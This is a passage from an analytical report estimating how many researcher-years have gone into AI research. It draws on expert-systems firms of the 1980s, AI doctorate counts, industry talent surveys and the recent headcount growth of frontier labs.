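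| Manufacturing, sales, support and administration | 1,350 | 11,800 |

The first two groups did about 11,000 researcher-years of work. Adding a fifth of the work of the knowledge engineers and maintainers brings the total to about 22,000, and adding all of it brings the total to about 64,000. The share of this work that is counted therefore affects the total more than the uncertainty about vendors' payrolls does.

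The choice of which workers to count also matters for the history of the field before 1995. Knowledge engineers could add more than half to the low estimate from papers for that period, about 90,000 researcher-years, while counting only developers and laboratory staff adds about an eighth. In a total running to 2024, even the full 76,000 person-years of expert-systems work would be about 5 percent of the lowest estimate, 1.5 million.

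The estimates from government budgets already include part of this work. About 30 percent of Symbolics' business came from the Defense Department and NASA, and vendors were also among the likely customers of public programmes such as Strategic Computing. Adding the two sets of researcher-years would count some people twice.

### Should knowledge engineers count?

The case for counting expert-system builders toward AI research effort is that they tested an approach to AI on a scale no university could afford. In the early 1980s it was reasonable to hope that a machine with enough hand-written rules would be good at almost anything. Thousands of people then wrote rules for real tasks, and the approach's weaknesses became hard to ignore. The systems didn't learn, so somebody had to update them whenever the task changed. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

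Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, described another weakness, which was that the typical system concentrated on a single task and its rules often didn't specify the limits of what it knew. Such a program can give a confident answer to a question outside its competence. The attempt to reach AGI with hand-written rules is an obvious candidate for a forecaster counting failed attempts, and the people who wrote the rules did most of the work on it.

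But researchers could have learned much of this without them. Bobrow and colleagues used Mycin, a medical program from a university laboratory, as their example. An engineer writing the five-hundredth loan-approval program was unlikely to discover anything about rules that the first fifty had not shown. Most of the systems were also too simple to test the approach. According to Software Memories' *AI memories*, only a few expert systems ever had thousands of rules.

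Knowledge engineering became less like research as it spread. Edward Feigenbaum, a founder of the field, had urged companies to build big, ambitious systems. By 1988 most had chosen modest ones, and Johnson and colleagues found that the tools were passing from specialist AI groups to ordinary computing departments. Harmon reported that one cheap tool, VP-Expert, had sold about 60,000 copies, many to schools, so its users were not all AI researchers.

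The developers of tools clearly meet CSET's standard of improving what AI systems can do. So do the people at Carnegie Mellon and DEC who found out how to make XCON work, since nobody had run such a large system in a factory before. But adding the next year's disk drives to its rules was maintenance. No survey shows how knowledge engineers and maintainers spent their time, so counting about a fifth of it as research is a sensible compromise. That gives about 20,000 researcher-years of commercial research in the United States from 1980 to 1993.

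### After 1987

The makers of Lisp machines failed first. Software companies had begun rewriting their tools in C, a common programming language, so customers could run them on cheaper workstations from companies such as Sun. Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt in 1987. Symbolics had 730 employees in January 1988 and was about to lay off a tenth of them, according to the Los Angeles Times (1988). Its product revenue for fiscal 1988 was $55.6 million, little more than half the figure from two years earlier. The Los Angeles Times' *Symbolics Posts Profit for 1st Time in 2 Years* reported that by late 1988 the company had 150 people in Chatsworth, about half as many as three years before. Symbolics filed for bankruptcy protection in 1993.

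The software vendors also struggled. Johnson and colleagues reported that all of the Gang of Four had lost money and cut staff in 1987 and 1988, and that most of the pioneering British companies were also losing money. Teknowledge closed its direct sales operation when it cut 60 jobs.

Symbolics and Teknowledge shed about 340 people between early 1987 and early 1988, only 4 percent of the total workforce of 8,700. Even if vendors had lost half their staff, commercial AI would have shrunk by only 16 percent unless their customers also cut back.

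At first many customers seem to have done the opposite. Johnson and colleagues contacted 29 leading banks in 1988 and found that 19 had expert systems in operation. They studied 12 of those in more depth, and at least seven had started using their first system within the previous year. Harmon also thought companies were increasing their commitment, and in early 1990 he announced that the AI winter was over. But both he and Ovum sold information about expert systems and had reason to be optimistic, and the banks were chosen because they were ahead of the rest. Many companies did abandon their expert systems during the 1990s, but there are no good figures for how many people this affected.

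Vendors kept closing or merging until about 1993. Computerworld's *AI burnout* (1994) named Inference, Carnegie Group and Neuron Data among the survivors, which by then were selling more practical products. Teknowledge and Carnegie Group lasted by becoming software developers for hire, and Texas Instruments by shifting to AI consulting, which by 1989 earned it far more than tools did. Established consulting firms were taking on the same work, and Arthur Andersen did the most.

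Nobody seems to have tracked where the people who lost their jobs went. Some probably moved to these consulting firms or to the computing departments of their former customers, where they could keep writing rules without calling it AI. Lucid, the leading seller of Lisp software, was already avoiding the terms "AI" and "expert systems" in 1988. Harmon expected almost everyone to be using the term "knowledge-based systems" by the end of 1990.

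## Doctorates and university faculty

Universities keep permanent records of the doctorates they award, so the people they train are easier to count than the expert-systems workforce. Someone who earns a doctorate has usually done several years of research already and may do many more. The number of AI doctorates awarded each year therefore measures how many trained people are entering the field, but not how many work in it.

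### Counting AI doctorates

The National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025) compares the three main counts of doctorates in the United States. The first comes from the Department of Education, to which universities that take part in federal student aid must report their degrees by subject. The second is the Survey of Earned Doctorates, which has gone to new doctorate recipients since 1957 and which over 90 percent of them answer. The third is the Computing Research Association's Taulbee Survey, which asks computing departments in the US and Canada about their students and staff. On average, 73 percent of American departments have answered it over the past 25 years.

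Only the Taulbee Survey gives a useful count of AI specialists. The official list of degree subjects has included a code for AI for at least a decade, but Stanford HAI found that very few universities use it. Most record AI graduates under general computer science, because AI is usually a specialty within that degree. Only four of the 136 departments covered by the Computing Research Association's *Artificial Intelligence & Data Science Programs* had their own AI doctoral programme in 2025, the first year the survey included the question.

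The Taulbee Survey began in the 1970s, but the series that Stanford HAI takes from it starts in 2010. In the early 2000s the survey had a single category for AI and robotics. It now has one category for AI and machine learning and another for robotics and computer vision, so a forecaster counting broad AI has to add the two.

| Year | New AI doctors | To industry | To academia | Industry share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
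| 2010 | 154 | 76 | 72 | 49% |
| 2015 | 123 | 77 | 42 | 63% |
| 2019 | 249 | 180 | 65 | 72% |
| 2022 | 362 | 280 | 79 | 77% |
| 2024 | 442 | 288 | 145 | 65% |

The number of new AI doctorates fell until 2015 and then grew by 15 percent a year. Over the whole period it grew by 8 percent a year, close to the 9 percent annual growth in AI papers in Stanford HAI's data.

These counts are much too low as totals, because they include only graduates known to have jobs in industry, academia or government. In 2024 another 17 or so were unemployed, self-employed or doing something else. Departments also didn't know what 28 percent of American computing PhDs did after graduating in 2025, according to the Computing Research Association's *Doctoral Programs*. Some departments don't respond at all. Our World in Data's *Employer of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada* puts the response rate at 61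 to 83 percent since 2004. Correcting for all three gaps brings the 2024 figure to about 870.

Another estimate of the number of AI doctorates starts from all computing doctorates. American universities awarded about 1,000 a year from 1997 to 2003 and more than 3,900 in 2023, according to the National Academies. AI's share of computer science doctorates rose from 14.2 percent to about 23 percent in the ten years to 2019, according to the *2021 AI Index Report*. Inside Higher Ed reports a Taulbee Survey figure of 28 percent for AI and machine learning. That share of the 2023 total is about 1,100 doctorates, which is probably a little high because the National Academies' definition of computing includes subjects such as digital arts and management information systems. About 900 a year seems reasonable.

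Stanford HAI also uses a wider definition that gives a far larger number, counting degrees in subjects that a White House report classed as relevant to AI. In 2024, American universities awarded about 6,000 doctorates in the software group, which includes applied mathematics, and 9,550 in the hardware group, which includes condensed-matter physics. Most of the recipients were probably not AI researchers.

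The newest figures suggest that growth may soon slow. In 63 departments that the Computing Research Association followed from 2020 to 2025, computer science doctorates rose 51 percent to a record 1,351, but the number of new doctoral students fell 15 percent in 2025. Since a computing doctorate takes a median of seven years from the start of graduate school, that drop will mostly affect the number of doctorates awarded in the early 2030s.

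### Before the surveys

American universities awarded their first computer science doctorates in 1965, so earlier AI doctorates were in other subjects. James Slagle, for example, wrote a program that solved calculus problems for his 1961 doctorate in mathematics at MIT.

Dissertation databases are the obvious place to start counting AI doctorates. The largest, ProQuest, generally has abstracts only from 1980, so searches for earlier theses have to rely on titles. A thesis with "heuristic programming" or "pattern recognition" in its title might be about AI, but someone has to read it to find out.

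Researchers can use academic genealogies, which record who supervised whom, to find theses that a keyword search misses. They can start with Minsky, McCarthy and Newell, then list their students and their students' students. This works well for the big American laboratories but badly for anyone who came to AI from elsewhere. Unlike genealogies, laboratory rosters include programmers and visitors who never earned a doctorate, but they often don't record how much of each person's time went to AI.

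Two incomplete lists can give a rough estimate of a total, including the people missing from both. Suppose a genealogy lists 60 people with early AI doctorates, a database search finds 80, and 40 people are on both lists. The genealogy includes half the people found by the database search. If it also includes half of all people with early AI doctorates, the total is 120. That is probably too low, because both lists are more likely to include people from famous laboratories.

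In *Development and Establishment in Artificial Intelligence* (1982), the sociologist James Fleck traced how a small early establishment, based at a few centres in the United States and Britain, trained many of the people who later ran AI research. His study is a good guide to which laboratories to search first, but it does not count everyone in the field.

### Into industry

The share of new AI PhDs going into industry rose from about half in 2010 to more than three quarters in 2022. Excluding graduates who were unemployed or had other kinds of work, the share fell from 72 percent in 2019 to 65 percent in 2024. Stanford HAI's 2024 figure already excludes those graduates, but the *2021 AI Index Report* includes them and so gives 65.7 percent for 2019.

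Stanford HAI's figures show that 66 of the 80 additional PhD graduates since 2022 went to academia, eight to industry and six to government, although Stanford HAI says that all the growth went to academia. The shift toward academia may already be over. Among all American computing PhD graduates in the Computing Research Association's fixed group of departments, the share going to industry fell from 63.1 percent in 2022 to 54.8 percent in 2024, then rose to 61.4 percent in 2025.

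Some people with doctorates who join companies continue to do research, and may do more of it than professors because they don't teach. Others work on products and stop doing research. The surveys record only the type of employer, so company staff numbers are a better guide to how much research these people do.

### Faculty and students

Professors are easier to count than other researchers, but they do only a small share of university research. The Computing Research Association's *Faculty Growth & Attrition* counts 5,556 staff in 110 computing departments in 2025. Of these, 3,571 were tenured or tenure-track professors, 518 were research staff or postdocs, and the rest mainly taught. The 141 departments in a separate count had 19,052 doctoral students.

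Neither count separates AI from the rest of computing. If AI's share of both is 28 percent, as it was for doctorates, the university research effort looks like this:

| Group | People in AI | Time on research | Researcher-years in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctoral students | 5,300 | 60% | 3,200 |
| Professors | 1,000 | 40% | 400 |
| Research staff and postdocs | 145 | 100% | 145 |

The shares of time spent on research are guesses, but students would do most of the work even if professors did research full time. Counting only faculty would leave out about nine tenths of the effort.

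Counting professors would also miss most of the growth. In 89 departments that reported every year, the number of professors grew by only 12 percent between 2020 and 2025, far less than the number of doctorates. In the last of those years, the number of professors fell at every rank. Longer comparisons are difficult because the survey did not formally define faculty roles until 2025, according to the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*. Earlier editions also based their trends on whichever departments answered each year.

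### China, Europe and Japan

No other country in these data has an equivalent of the Taulbee series. Stanford HAI uses OECD figures for international comparisons, but these cover computing as a whole and leave out China and India. Counting AI degree programmes would not help much in Europe, where the *2021 AI Index Report* found that the vast majority of specialised AI courses were at master's level.

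Zeki's headcount of AI authors and inventors gives a rough idea of how many people with doctorates work on AI in each country. The figures below are for 2025 and come from Stanford HAI:

| Country | Authors and inventors | Share with a doctorate | Implied number of doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 220,520 | 42% | 92,600 |
| Germany | 48,520 | 26% | 12,500 |
| United Kingdom | 34,370 | 51% | 17,600 |
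| France | 18,820 | 41% | 7,700 |
| Japan | 6,280 | 36% | 2,200 |

The figure for Japan is suspiciously low. Zeki finds fewer people there than in Singapore, so it probably covers Japanese researchers poorly.

Zeki doesn't cover China, and American surveys provide little information about researchers there. Chinese students earn about a fifth of new American doctorates in computing, judging by the National Academies' figures. Yet only 23 of the 1,472 graduates of all nationalities whose location was known in 2025 took jobs in China. More may have gone, since departments didn't know where another 621 were. Even so, the number is tiny compared with the 30,000 active AI researchers Digital Science counted in China, most of whom must have trained outside the United States.

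### From doctorates to researchers

The stock-and-flow method turns yearly doctorates into a number of active researchers. Each year, some people leave and others enter:

this year's researchers = last year's researchers × (1 − x) + E

Here x is the share of researchers who leave during the year and E is the number who enter. A field with 3,000 researchers that loses 5 percent of them and gains 300 has 3,000 − 150 + 300 = 3,150 the next year. If the same share leaves every year, the average career lasts 1/x years, so a 5 percent exit rate means an average of 20 years.

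The number of researchers can grow while the number of new doctorates falls. In the Taulbee series, new AI doctorates fell from 154 in 2010 to 123 in 2015. But if 1,500 people were already working in the field and 75 left, 123 entrants would still have raised the total to 1,548.

If entry grows at a steady rate g, there is no need to work through every year:

researchers = E × (1 + g) / (g + x)

Students need a separate calculation because they do research before they enter this count. The departments that the Computing Research Association followed had 10,056 computer science doctoral students in 2025, or 7.4 for each doctorate awarded. If students spend 60 percent of their time on research, that comes to about 4.5 researcher-years per doctorate, including the work of students who never finish.

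For a worked example, suppose the US and Canada awarded 900 AI doctorates in 2024, after growth of 8 percent a year since 1956. Suppose also that two thirds of each year's doctors went on to full-time AI research. Students then did about 4,050 researcher-years of work in 2024 and 55,000 since 1956. The number of working doctors depends on how long they stay:

| Average career | Leave each year | Working doctors in 2024 | Cumulative effort, with students |
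|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 20% | 2,300 | 86,000 |
| 10 years | 10% | 3,600 | 103,000 |
| 20 years | 5% | 5,000 | 122,000 |
| 40 years | 2.5% | 6,200 | 138,000 |

Making careers eight times as long raises the total by only 60 percent. The total includes students' work, which doesn't depend on how long their later careers last. And in a growing field, most people with doctorates entered recently, so few have had time for a long career. In a field that had long stayed the same size, the same change would multiply the number of working people with doctorates by eight. The assumed growth implies about five AI doctorates in 1956, which is surely too many, but the error hardly affects the total.

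Nobody has good data on how long AI researchers stay in research. For professors, the Computing Research Association's figures suggest that only about 2.5 percent a year leave universities altogether. The median department lost two people in 2025, from an average staff of about 50, and 38 percent of departures were to other academic jobs. The rate might be higher if the workforce were older, since 39 percent of departures were retirements.

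Few professors seem to leave for companies. Industry accounted for 7.5 percent of the departures in 2025, and the *2021 AI Index Report* counted 33 AI professors who left for industry in 2019, down from 42 in 2018. Research careers at companies are probably shorter, because companies move people into management or product work. An average career length of 10 to 20 years seems reasonable for the field as a whole.

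### Researchers without AI doctorates

The totals in the example are small compared with other estimates. If North America awarded a quarter of the world's AI doctorates, the world total would be about 340,000 to 550,000 researcher-years, well below the 1.5 million at the low end of the estimate from papers. Zeki's data imply that 92,600 American AI authors and inventors have doctorates, at least 15 times the example's figure for the US and Canada together. Some of the difference comes from immigrants and from people who only use AI, but many of these researchers must have doctorates in other subjects.

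Nearly all of the first AI researchers had trained in other fields. At Dartmouth, McCarthy and Minsky had doctorates in mathematics, and Ray Solomonoff had a master's degree in physics. Herbert Simon, who helped write the Logic Theorist, had a doctorate in political science. Counting only people with AI doctorates would therefore leave out everyone at AI's founding event.

Many recent researchers have no doctorate. Of the American authors and inventors that Zeki identified in 2025, 34 percent had a master's degree as their highest qualification and 13 percent a bachelor's. Alec Radford, the first author of OpenAI's original GPT paper, had only a bachelor's degree. Dividing the number of American doctorate holders by 0.42 would account for researchers without doctorates in 2025, but Zeki's data go back only to 2010.

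Both gaps make the total too low, but they affect estimates of growth differently. In the early decades, AI doctorates increased partly because universities were starting to recognise the subject, so counting them overstates the growth in researchers. Since 2012, counting doctorates has probably understated that growth, because companies can hire people with master's degrees much faster than universities can train PhDs.

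## Industry researchers from 2012 to 2022, and since

Companies hired most of North America's new AI PhDs after 2012, but few companies published how many researchers they employed. The evidence consists of some annual accounts, executives' statements, press reports, and two estimates of the world's AI talent that differ by about a factor of ten.

### What companies disclosed

DeepMind left the best record of its staff and their cost, because the London laboratory remained a British company after Google bought it in 2014 and had to file accounts with its staff costs and average number of employees. In 2016 it had about 400 employees, who cost about $138 million, or $345,000 each. OpenAI, which began as an American nonprofit, reported 52 employees in its tax filing for 2016.

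There is no comparable series for Google Brain or Facebook AI Research, two of the most influential laboratories of the 2010s. They were departments of much larger companies, which didn't have to report their staff separately. When executives did give figures, they often described a much bigger group than the research laboratory:

| Organisation | Date | People | Who they were |
|---|---|---|---|
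| DeepMind | 2016 | about 400 | All employees |
| OpenAI | 2016 | 52 | All employees |
| Microsoft AI and Research Group | September 2016 | over 5,000 | Researchers and product engineers, including the Bing and Cortana teams |
| Baidu's AI group | March 2017 | about 1,300 | Researchers and engineers, about 300 of them in Baidu Research |

These groups add up to about 6,750 people. Excluding Microsoft's group and counting only Baidu's research arm lowers the total to about 750. That is too low, because Microsoft Research employed many AI researchers, but most of the 6,750 people built search engines and other products.

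Other Chinese laboratories are even harder to count. Epoch AI, a research institute that compiles data on the industry, has not yet covered Alibaba because too little information is available. For *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) assembled yearly data on four laboratories. The data start in 2014 for DeepMind and 2016 for OpenAI, but only in 2023 for DeepSeek, the one Chinese company.

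### Tencent's 300,000 and Element AI's 22,000

In December 2017, the Chinese internet company Tencent published an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 AI researchers and industry practitioners, according to IndustryWeek's *Just How Shallow is the Artificial Intelligence Talent Pool?*. Press coverage usually gave the higher figure and described it as about 200,000 people working in industry and 100,000 students.

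Two months later Element AI, a Montreal company that built AI software for other businesses, searched LinkedIn and estimated that there were about 22,000 AI researchers with PhDs, of whom about 3,000 were looking for work. According to BetaKit's *Element AI global talent report finds Canada has third-largest concentration*, to be counted, a profile had to mention AI and a specific concept such as deep learning, and show experience with the Python programming language or with the software libraries TensorFlow or Theano.

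Accounts of the search disagree about which doctorates qualified. IndustryWeek says they had to date from 2015 or later, while BetaKit says 2015 or earlier, so that everyone had some work experience. BetaKit's version is more believable, because the US and Canada awarded a few hundred AI doctorates a year at the time, and the world could hardly have produced 22,000 in about three years.

If BetaKit is right, Element AI left out everyone who had graduated in the previous two years. With growth of 8 to 11 percent a year and careers of 10 to 20 years, the last two years' graduates make up between a fifth and a third of all working researchers with doctorates.

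The difference between the two estimates is mostly a difference in who qualified. Tencent's figure can be cut down to about the size of Element AI's by applying similar conditions:

| Condition | People left |
|---|---|
| Tencent's higher figure | 300,000 |
| Not a student | 200,000 |
| Has a doctorate (42%) | 84,000 |
| Has a LinkedIn profile that the search could find (50%) | 42,000 |
| Lists the required terms and tools (50%) | 21,000 |

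The 42 percent is Zeki's figure for American AI authors and inventors in 2025. The last two percentages are guesses, and different ones would change the result. Still, ordinary assumptions can explain the difference between the two estimates. The LinkedIn condition probably excluded most researchers in China, where few people used the site.

Tencent's figure is too high as a measure of research effort because it includes many practitioners who applied existing methods to their employers' problems. Element AI's is too low because it leaves out people without doctorates. Neither company was neutral. IndustryWeek notes that the size of the talent pool matters to businesses deciding whether to build their own AI teams or pay outside firms, and Element AI was one of those firms.

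### Element AI's later reports

Element AI's 2019 report counted 22,400 people who published papers at leading AI conferences in 2018, up 19 percent from 2017 and 36 percent from 2015, according to VentureBeat (2019). The previous year's figure of 22,000 is similar only by coincidence, because it came from LinkedIn and included people who had not published at these conferences.

The 36 percent rise over three years works out to 11 percent a year, the same rate Davidson chose for the whole field. Element AI covered 21 conferences, up from three the year before. It must have recalculated the earlier years, because adding 18 conferences would have raised the number of authors by far more than 19 percent. The figure also leaves out many company researchers. TechHQ's *There’s a global AI talent shortage, and a lack of diversity* notes that Element AI acknowledged possible gaps in its coverage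 of private labs, think tanks and independent researchers.

The LinkedIn count grew much faster, from 22,000 to more than 36,000 in a year. The number of AI specialists probably did not rise by 66 percent while the number of conference authors rose by 19 percent. The 2019 search was for "self-identified" specialists, so the new figure may include people without doctorates. AI had also become a desirable skill to list on a profile, and anyone could list it.

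In 2020 Element AI changed its method again, counting authors of arXiv preprints instead of conference authors, because conferences have a limited number of places and so miss part of the field's growth. That argument is reasonable, but arXiv's growth overstates the growth in researchers. The three reports can't be joined into a series. ServiceNow, an American software company, bought Element AI at the end of 2020.

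### Growth at frontier labs since 2022

Staff numbers at frontier labs have grown much faster than any measure of the whole field. Cunningham and colleagues cite Epoch AI's estimate that total staff at these companies doubled or tripled every year from 2023 to 2025. They get the same rate from Whitfill and Wu's data for OpenAI and Anthropic from 2022 to 2024.

The two sources cover some of the same companies, but Epoch AI takes its figures from company statements and press reports, while Whitfill and Wu use PitchBook, a commercial database. Their agreement is therefore somewhat reassuring.

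The individual counts for 2023 come from The Information. The later Anthropic figures come from the company's filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission for its planned stock-market listing, as reported in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*.

| Company | Earlier count | Later count | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 375 (February 2023) | 770 (late 2023) | 2.1 |
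| Cohere | 150 (January 2023) | 275 (late 2023) | 1.8 |
| Anthropic | 85 (start of 2023) | 300 (late 2023) | 3.5 |
| Anthropic | about 940 (end of 2024) | 5,300 (September 2026) | 5.6 |

Anthropic's staff grew 62-fold from the start of 2023 to September 2026, or about threefold a year. OpenAI has reportedly been planning for 8,000 employees by the end of 2026, according to the headline of AI Scroll's *OpenAI Doubles Down*. That source is weak, and the figure is a hiring target rather than a staff count.

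The estimated growth rate differs considerably between sources. Revelio Labs' *How many employees does Anthropic have?* gives 617 employees for 2023 and 4,747 for June 2026. The second figure is consistent with the filing, but the first is about twice The Information's. If Anthropic had 617 employees at the end of 2023, its staff grew only 2.3-fold a year. Commercial databases have also given much higher figures for OpenAI than press reports have.

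Press reports have their own weakness, because nobody knows how old their numbers are. Epoch AI warns that a company may have obtained a figure months before it was published. If a company triples its staff every year, a four-month-old count is about 30 percent too low. For some purposes, Epoch AI fills the gaps by assuming that staff numbers kept growing at the average rate of the previous six months, so a recent figure may be partly a projection.

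Reorganisations can look like growth too. When Google merged Google Brain into DeepMind in 2023, the new division had far more staff than DeepMind alone, but the merger created no new researchers. Epoch AI's choice of companies may also exaggerate growth, since it prioritises those that are near the frontier or commercially important. Companies that failed or stayed small are less likely to be included, and they presumably grew more slowly.

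### Payroll as a proxy

Payroll, which company accounts often include, is a poor proxy for headcount because pay per person has changed too much. Anthropic spent $1.711 billion on personnel in its latest quarter, up from $489 million a year earlier, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*. At DeepMind's 2016 cost of $345,000 per employee a year, that rate of spending would pay for about 20,000 employees, almost four times as many as Anthropic has.

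About $1.1 billion of the quarter's spending was stock compensation, which depends on Anthropic's valuation. Personnel costs fell from $1.857 billion in the previous quarter even though the company was expanding, so estimating headcount from payroll would suggest that it had shrunk.

Studies that need the cost of a researcher also have trouble measuring pay. Whitfill and Wu could divide staff spending by headcount for DeepMind and for OpenAI's nonprofit years. For most other years and companies, they relied on job advertisements, salary websites and news reports, and assumed that salary was 40 percent of total pay. They acknowledge that these figures involve a lot of estimation.

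### How many of the staff do research

Frontier labs now employ many salespeople, lawyers and support staff. PitchBook doesn't separate them from researchers and engineers, so Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research staff made up a constant share of the total.

That share has probably fallen since these companies began selling products on a large scale. Epoch AI studied job advertisements and found that sales and related work had become the largest hiring category at both OpenAI and Anthropic. *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, a newsletter article, put that category at about 40 percent of openings at each company, but only 6 percent at DeepMind, where 36 percent of openings were in research. DeepMind can leave distribution to the rest of Google, according to the article.

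Job openings are a poor guide to how many people a company already employs. Epoch AI notes that a single advertisement may lead to one hire, ten or none, and a team with 20 openings may be large or may not exist yet. The two studies also differ on who was hiring chip designers. Epoch AI found 21 openings at OpenAI for work on custom chips, while the newsletter found hardware openings only at DeepMind. The data may have been collected at different times, or the jobs sorted differently.

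A fall in the share of staff who do research affects the current number of researchers much more than their annual growth rate. If 80 percent of Anthropic's 85 employees did research at the start of 2023 and only 40 percent of its 5,300 do now, the number of researchers rose from 68 to 2,120. That is 2.5-fold growth a year, compared with threefold for the whole staff. If the share were still 80 percent, there would now be 4,240 researchers.

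Comparisons between companies need the same care. Epoch AI tries to count only permanent full-time employees, so it leaves out contractors who label data. For Google, it counts only DeepMind's staff, but for OpenAI it counts all staff, including many people whose equivalents at Google work outside DeepMind. The count may also miss some Google employees who do AI research outside DeepMind.

### Job moves

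Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025) reports that Anthropic's seven founders all came from OpenAI. Their move gave the new company seven people without changing the number of people working on AI. Jan Leike later made the same move after helping to lead a safety research team at OpenAI. Other hires didn't come from AI research jobs, including Anthropic's technology chief, who came from the payments company Stripe, and its head of information security, who came from Netflix. They increased the headcount but did not necessarily add any research.

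Moves between the labs seem to be common. *#2 AI Labs*, an analysis of staff retention, found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. The ratio between DeepMind and Anthropic was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor. These ratios don't show how many people moved, and OpenAI and DeepMind had more staff to lose. But they suggest that part of Anthropic's growth came directly from its rivals.

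In the same analysis, 67 percent of OpenAI's recruits were still there after two years, which means that about 18 percent left each year. This is too high to use as the exit rate in a stock-and-flow estimate, because many of those who left must have carried on doing AI research elsewhere.

Universities also lost staff to companies. In 2015 Uber quickly built a research group by hiring about 40 people from a robotics centre at Carnegie Mellon. Some academics work for both a university and a company. Observer describes Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, as a professor at Johns Hopkins University, so a headcount that added company staff to faculty lists could count him twice.

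A move from a university can still increase research effort. If a professor who spent 40 percent of her time on research takes a full-time research job at a company, annual effort rises by 0.6 researcher-years. If the university also replaces her, the field gains another person, but that gain appears in the university's figures and has little to do with how fast the company is growing.

A simple formula shows how much the labs' hiring adds to the growth of the field. Let w be the labs' share of all AI researchers, G their growth over a year, and m the proportion of their new researchers who were already in the field. If nobody fills the jobs that those people leave, then

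addition to the field's growth = w × G × (1 − m)

If the labs employ 2 percent of all researchers and triple their research staff in a year, their growth rate, G, is 200 percent. If 70 percent of the new hires were already working on AI, the labs add 0.02 × 200 × 0.3 = 1.2 percentage points to the field's growth. A forecaster who assumed that the whole field had tripled would greatly overestimate its growth.

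Whether someone who changes jobs adds to the number of AI researchers depends on how AI research is defined. Someone who leaves a speech-recognition team for a frontier lab adds nothing to the count for AI as a whole, but may be new to general-intelligence work. Under the narrowest definition, the labs make up much of the field, so their growth of two to three times a year may be fairly close to the field's.

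### An estimate for 2012 and 2022

Nobody seems to have counted how many AI researchers worked at companies worldwide in 2012. The most useful figure for about that time is the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' count of computer research scientists, which implies that 2,700 to 5,300 worked on AI outside universities. If the United States had a third of the total, there were about 8,000 to 16,000 worldwide. This estimate is probably low, because many engineers who developed AI systems had other job titles.

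Counting papers gives a higher estimate. Stanford HAI's series implies about 94,000 AI papers in 2012. If companies produced 11.5 percent of them, as they did in 2024, they published about 10,800. If a paper took other researchers 0.5 to 2 researcher-years, and company researchers wrote half as many papers per researcher-year, each company paper represents 1 to 4 researcher-years. The total is then about 11,000 to 43,000 researcher-years.

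Element AI's LinkedIn count gives a low estimate of the number of industry researchers in 2022. If 60 percent of the 22,000 PhDs it counted worked at companies, companies employed about 13,000 at the start of 2018. Dividing by 0.42 to include researchers without doctorates gives 31,000, and growth of 11 percent a year brings that to about 50,000 by mid-2022.

Tencent's count gives a high estimate of the number of company researchers. If half of the 200,000 people it counted as employed in 2017 did work that improved AI systems, companies had 100,000 researchers that year. With growth of 15 percent a year, they would have had about 200,000 in 2022.

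The paper method gives the same range for 2022 if company researchers had become more secretive by then and wrote a quarter as many papers per researcher-year as everyone else. Companies would have published about 25,000 papers, each representing 2 to 8 researcher-years. The match is partly luck, since all three calculations depend on guesses.

| Company researchers worldwide | 2012 | 2022 | Growth per year |
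|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 8,000 | 50,000 | 20% |
| High | 40,000 | 200,000 | 17% |

Comparing the low figure for one year with the high figure for the other makes little sense, because one is a narrow count and the other a wide one. It would give annual growth of 38 percent from the low 2012 figure to the high 2022 figure, or 2 percent from the high 2012 figure to the low 2022 figure.

Even 17 to 20 percent may be too high. The paper method gives a high growth rate largely because of the assumption that companies became more secretive. If they had published the same number of papers per researcher-year in both years, the number of company researchers would have grown by only 9 percent a year, the same rate as their papers.

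As a check, the Taulbee figures show that the number of new AI PhDs going into industry grew by 11 percent a year from 2010 to 2022. All of that growth came after 2015, at a rate of 20 percent a year. About 15 percent a year seems a reasonable central estimate for growth in company researchers from 2012 to 2022.

The field as a whole grew more slowly than that. Suppose companies had 100,000 researchers in 2022, in the middle of the range, and 25,000 in 2012. Suppose also that each paper from universities and other organisations took one researcher-year, which gives about 83,000 researcher-years in 2012 and 193,000 in 2022. The total then rose from 108,000 to 293,000, or by about 10 percent a year, close to Davidson's 11 percent.

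If growth was steady, the company estimates add up to between 230,000 and 1 million researcher-years of AI research from 2012 to 2022. Even the low figure is larger than the total effort in the doctorates example, which covered the US and Canada from 1956 to 2024. The low figure is also at least twelve times the low and middle estimates for commercial expert-systems research in the United States.

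### From 2022 to 2026

Frontier labs were a tiny part of this workforce at the start of the recent boom. OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere together had about 610 employees in early 2023, equal to 1.2 percent of the low estimate of company researchers in 2022. Even if they had tripled their staff and every new employee had been a researcher from outside the field, the number of company researchers would have grown by at most 2.4 percent.

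If the number of AI researchers at companies kept growing at 15 percent a year, it reached about 175,000 in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI would together have about 13,300 employees if OpenAI reached its reported staffing target. If half of those employees do research, the two companies have about 4 percent of all company researchers. Headcounts don't include the work of AI agents.

The labs account for an even smaller share of the field's cumulative effort, because most of their staff joined recently. If Anthropic grew at a constant percentage rate from 85 employees at the start of 2023 to 5,300 in September 2026, its staff, including those in sales and administration, did about 4,700 person-years of work over that period. They did about two thirds of it in the final twelve months.

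## Published estimates compared

Very few people have published an estimate of the total research effort in AI. Most available figures come from studies that needed only a narrower quantity, such as the current number of researchers or its growth rate. Those studies could use rough numbers because the numbers hardly affected their results, so adding them up to estimate a total is risky.

### niplav's total

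The most complete published estimate is by the pseudonymous writer niplav, who entered it in a contest for back-of-the-envelope models in February 2025. It gives a total of 150,000 to 5.4 million researcher-years, with a mean of 1.7 million.

niplav wanted the number for an argument about deep learning. In a 2019 essay called "The Bitter Lesson", the AI researcher Rich Sutton argued that general methods which exploit more computing power keep beating methods that build in human knowledge. One way to read this is that deep learning is all there is to intelligence, and that there is no cleverer way of thinking left to find. The evidence for that reading is that smart people have spent a very long time looking for one, and niplav tried to work out how long.

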